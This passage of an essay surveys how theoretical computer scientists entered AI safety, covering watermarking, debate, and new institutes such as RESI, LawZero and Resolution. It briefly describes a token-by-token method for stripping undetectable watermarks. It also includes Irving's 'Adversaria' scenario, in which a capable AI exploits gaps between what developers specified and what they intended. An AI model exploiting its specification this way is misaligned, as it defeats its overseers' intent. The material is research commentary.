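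Many proofs about why neural networks learn so well came after the models they describe. This is another common complaint about theory, but it doesn't fit the research here. Aaronson had his watermark before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI announced one for ChatGPT about four years later, under legal pressure, and the delay was mainly commercial. Work on debate is, if anything, early, since its theorists are trying to prepare for systems that people can no longer check directly.

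Theorists can also reply that impossibility results still hold as models improve. Christ, Gunn and Zamir proved that a user can remove any undetectable watermark by requesting one token at a time and supplying the text generated so far as the start of the next answer. This works on any model, however advanced, if its interface lets the user set how the answer begins. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, the attack would have raised the cost of an 8,000-token response from $0.48 to about $960, so it was hardly practical. The theorem also doesn't cover watermarks that meet a weaker standard than undetectability.

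Definitions may be more useful to engineers than impossibility results. Dathathri and colleagues found that researchers were using "non-distortion" to mean several things, so they defined levels of it from weak to strong. They chose one for Gemini, because stronger levels make the watermark harder to detect and weaker ones can reduce the quality and variety of the text. AISI hopes for something similar in alignment, and compares it to how the concept of entropy made information theory tractable. Research on debate has not yet produced a comparable example.

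The newest reply is that AI has made proofs much faster to produce. siddevic reports that AI systems now solve research-level theory problems from a single prompt. GPT-5.6 can solve one this way that he and his co-authors posed as open in 2024. He describes a discussion at the Simons Institute, led by Hsin-Yuan Huang, about what this means for the field. Mistral has already published machine-checked proofs for its watermark.

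Faster proofs should help with many of the open problems on AISI's list, such as whether prover-estimator debate needs an exponential-time algorithm. But proofs can't show whether the evidence in a real argument is independent, and AISI wants researchers to test that by experiment.

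## What theorists did next, and what else drew them

Within about sixteen months of the April 2025 workshop on safety-guaranteed language models, four of its speakers had helped start AI safety nonprofits. Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025. Geoffrey Irving and Daniel Murfet were on the founding team of Resolution, which launched in June 2026, and Shafi Goldwasser co-founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) that August. All four had worked on safety before they spoke, so the workshop didn't bring them into the field. It could still have helped them decide to start something new, and the case for this is strongest with Goldwasser.

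### Goldwasser and RESI

Goldwasser was director of the Simons Institute when Adam Kalai, then at Microsoft, gave a talk on programming puzzles at its August 2023 workshop. Three years later the two of them founded RESI with the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan. Kalai had by then moved into full-time work on safety, and according to RESI he left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to help found it.

But the founders had worked together before the institute took up language models. Goldwasser and Kalai co-authored a 2020 paper about learning when an adversary chooses the test examples, and Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan co-authored a 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors. None of them is known to have credited the institute's events. As director, Goldwasser could also influence the program, so the special year may have been as much a result of her interest in AI as a cause of it.

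RESI, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, works somewhat like the Simons Institute. It plans to have working groups, each with its own leaders, and an active visitor program. If Goldwasser took anything from Berkeley, it may well have been this format.

RESI aims to make AI "safe by design". Researchers would specify a safety property, then build a mechanism whose guarantee they can analyze before deployment. Testing can find failures but can't show that no important ones remain. RESI's main precedent is cryptography, where people invented codes, broke them and patched them until researchers defined security precisely and found methods that met the definitions under explicit assumptions. Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave one such definition in 1982. Roughly, seeing an encrypted message shouldn't help an eavesdropper work out anything useful about its contents.

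Nobody has a comparable definition for a superintelligent system. RESI's possible first directions include verification, incentives, modular architectures, and cryptographic and legal mechanisms, but it has not yet settled on topics or chosen working group leaders. It also plans to study composition, meaning whether a guarantee about one model still holds when developers connect it to tools, people and other models. This matters because companies increasingly use models as parts of larger systems.

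An obvious objection is that all this will take too long. RESI first replies that it "has to be" fast enough, which is a weak argument, but then gives some reasons. Cryptographers have several times made rapid progress after strong researchers took up the same well-chosen problems. AI tools can speed up the research, and partial results can be useful along the way.

But cryptography took much longer to reach ordinary users. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, Goldwasser and Micali's definition came six years later, and most people had no use for this work until they began shopping online in the 1990s. The argument from AI tools is stronger, since AI systems now prove hard theorems. But it's less clear whether they can find the right definitions, and Aaronson suspects that defining what we want from an AI is most of the problem. Watermarking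 supports the point about partial results, because it reached products without anyone first solving alignment.

### Bengio had already changed direction

Bengio is a machine-learning researcher rather than a theorist, but he is the only founder known to have publicly linked his new organization to a talk at the institute. He wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that he had described its research plan "at a high level" in that talk. The plan is to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It would treat what people write as evidence about those people, not as truth, and estimate the probability that a given statement is true. Developers could use it in a guardrail that estimates how likely an AI agent's proposed action is to cause harm and rejects the action if the risk is too high.

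However, Bengio traces LawZero to a change of scientific direction in 2023. When it launched, less than seven weeks after the workshop, it already had more than 15 researchers and several large donors, and had been incubated at Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded (LawZero, 2025). He must have been well into the project when he spoke. The idea therefore didn't come from the Simons Institute, which gave him a platform and perhaps some useful criticism from theorists.

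### Christiano and Aaronson

The two best-known moves from theory to alignment happened before the institute held any event on language models. Paul Christiano moved first. As an MIT undergraduate, he worked with Aaronson on quantum money, which uses quantum physics to make banknotes that nobody can copy. He then did a doctorate in quantum computing at Berkeley under Umesh Vazirani while working part-time on AI safety. Afterwards, he left quantum computing and helped start OpenAI's safety group.

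Vazirani had also been Aaronson's adviser, and he helped organize the April 2025 workshop. Berkeley's theory group therefore links several of the main people, but their interest in safety doesn't seem to have come from Vazirani. Christiano was working on it years before Vazirani helped organize a workshop about it. If either influenced the other on this subject, it may well have been Christiano, the student, who influenced Vazirani.

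Aaronson says he followed his former student Christiano. In *OpenAI!*, his June 2022 account, he recounts that readers of his blog asked what it would take for him to work on alignment, and he replied that he'd need a technical question he might be able to answer. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask if he was serious. Aaronson had known about people who worried about AI risk since about 2005 but had kept his distance. He credits his change of mind to Christiano's groundwork and to the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, which made the worry seem more like prudence than science fiction.

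All this happened fourteen months before the August 2023 workshop. Aaronson's one-year leave at OpenAI became two, and he then got a three-year grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, to build his group in Austin. By late 2025 he was recruiting doctoral students and postdocs and asking alignment researchers to send in problems, since he wanted the group to be "a sort of theory consulting shop". A young theorist can stay in a group like this for several years, much longer than a usual visit to the Simons Institute.

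### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Irving was chief scientist, set out to recruit theorists directly. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) invited specialists in machine-checked proof to a meeting in London that October. He wrote that a core aim of both the fund and the conference was to get more experts in complexity theory and several other areas working on safety, "including people who have not worked in the space before". The fund offered theorists money to pursue a question the organizers of the Berkeley workshop had raised, whether theory could help with safety.

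UK AISI later announced the first 60 grants and £12 million of new funding, which brought its total support to £27 million. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

Irving encouraged newcomers in his keynote, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. He argued that people have put only a few thousand person-years into alignment, mostly on a handful of approaches, so someone with a different background has a decent chance of finding something important. He pointed out that all of public-key cryptography rests on a small number of ideas.

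He also borrowed an idea from the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five worlds we might live in, depending on how hard certain problems are. Irving described two for alignment. In "Adversaria", a capable AI exploits any gap between what its developers specified and what they intended, so safety methods have to withstand the worst case. In "Basinland", training tends to settle into stable patterns of behavior, and imperfect methods are enough once developers get close to a good one. Nobody knows which world we're in, but theorists would presumably be most useful in Adversaria, because they are used to worst-case guarantees.

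Irving advised writing problems down in the language of each discipline. This fits Aaronson's experience, since he had asked for an answerable question. The Simons Institute could do the same at a workshop, but AISI could also fund whoever took up a problem.

### Resolution

Irving and colleagues from AISI's alignment team then launched a nonprofit called Sequent with researchers from Timaeus, where Murfet was head of research. Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution because a friend and former colleague had just launched a startup called Sequent, as Irving explains in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. Coefficient Giving awarded Resolution up to $160 million. Of this, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The foundation's chief executive called the award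 "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", as reported in Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

The Simons Institute began with $60 million for ten years of work on all of theoretical computer science. Resolution's base grant alone is nearly twice that, without adjusting for inflation. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, whereas turning a proposal into a Simons program takes more than a year. Resolution hopes to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and it is inviting theorists to apply at salaries well above academic norms.

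The institute may have played some part here too. Irving and Murfet both spoke at the April 2025 workshop, and in his invitation to the London conference four months later, Irving gave Timaeus's research as an example of what he was looking for. They may have begun talking in Berkeley, but both already worked on alignment theory, which is a small field, and there is no known account of how they met.

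### Other places to go

Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) in September. It will be in the San Francisco Bay Area, not far from the Simons Institute in Berkeley, and will begin its first full research semester in January 2027. Tsimerman isn't a theoretical computer scientist, and he had already co-authored a 2025 paper on the ways AI might kill everyone. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes plans for seminars, working groups and guest lectures to teach newcomers existing theories. A Simons semester on alignment might have looked similar.

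Theorists could also learn about the subject at their own conferences. The three-day workshop at STOC in Salt Lake City in June 2026 included questions such as how to trace a model's behavior to its training data and how to align a system with the preferences of people who disagree. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety gaining ground in computer science departments generally. In it, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic." With so much interest elsewhere, some theorists would probably have moved into safety even if the institute had never held a workshop on language models.

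### AI begins to settle theory's open problems

Theorists had a new reason to think about AI in the second half of 2026. In August an internal OpenAI model solved ten significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science (Aaronson, 2026, *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*). On October 6 OpenAI released 372 more results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) called that day one of the biggest in mathematical history.

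One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that for many optimization problems, finding an approximate answer even slightly better than a standard method's is NP-hard. Another result, L = BPL, means that if a randomized program can solve a problem with very little memory, so can an ordinary program. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) says that in January he had expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture to take another 10 to 20 years. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof of the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the paper almost unreadable without AI help, but thought mathematics might become "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out.

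This could push theorists toward safety in several ways. Those whose open problems have been solved will need new ones. Those who doubted that AI could become powerful enough to be dangerous have now seen it outdo researchers in their own field. The same systems also speed up work on alignment theory, which Resolution's founders gave as a reason for launching when they did. None of this depends on the Simons Institute. But LawZero, Resolution and MAISI all came before the October release, so the release can't explain why their founders moved into safety. Any effect on other theorists' careers will take longer to show.

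So far, much of the profession's response has been about protecting itself. After a Simons Institute working group issued a report, a group of theory faculty responded with a statement on hiring, quoted in *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026). The faculty want departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and to check more carefully that the candidate understands them. We have not found the working group's report, so we do not know whether any of its recommendations concern safety.

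Nikhil Srivastava, a mathematician with posts at Berkeley and the Simons Institute, is a member of AGMAI, an independent group that advises AI companies on how to release mathematical results. Its purpose, too, is to look after mathematics. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which followed a summit at Harvard in October, goes a little further. It recommends, among its main proposals, that universities, companies and governments build partnerships to advance discovery, human understanding and AI safety.

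Omer Reingold, who writes on Stanford's theory blog, made the most direct appeal to theorists. A week before the October release, Reingold (2026), in *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning*, told senior colleagues to "snap out of it" and stop hoping that their work could stay much the same. Most of the essay is about universities, students and what mathematicians offer society, but it ends with alignment, which he considers a professional duty. He argues that AI models are mathematical objects and that nobody could have developed them without the collective work of mathematicians. He thinks theorists in particular have a critical role in governing the models so that they serve people instead of harming them.

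Reingold doesn't mention the Simons Institute or propose any particular research. He says that some theorists have long called for more work on how computation affects society, and that "it is time for many more to heed that call", which suggests he didn't think many had. Canonne (2026), in *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, took up his point about senior researchers' duty to their students and asked what society pays theorists to do. In a follow-up on November 1, *A Subversive Message of Hope*, Reingold urged theorists not to treat the future as beyond their control, but he did not return to alignment.
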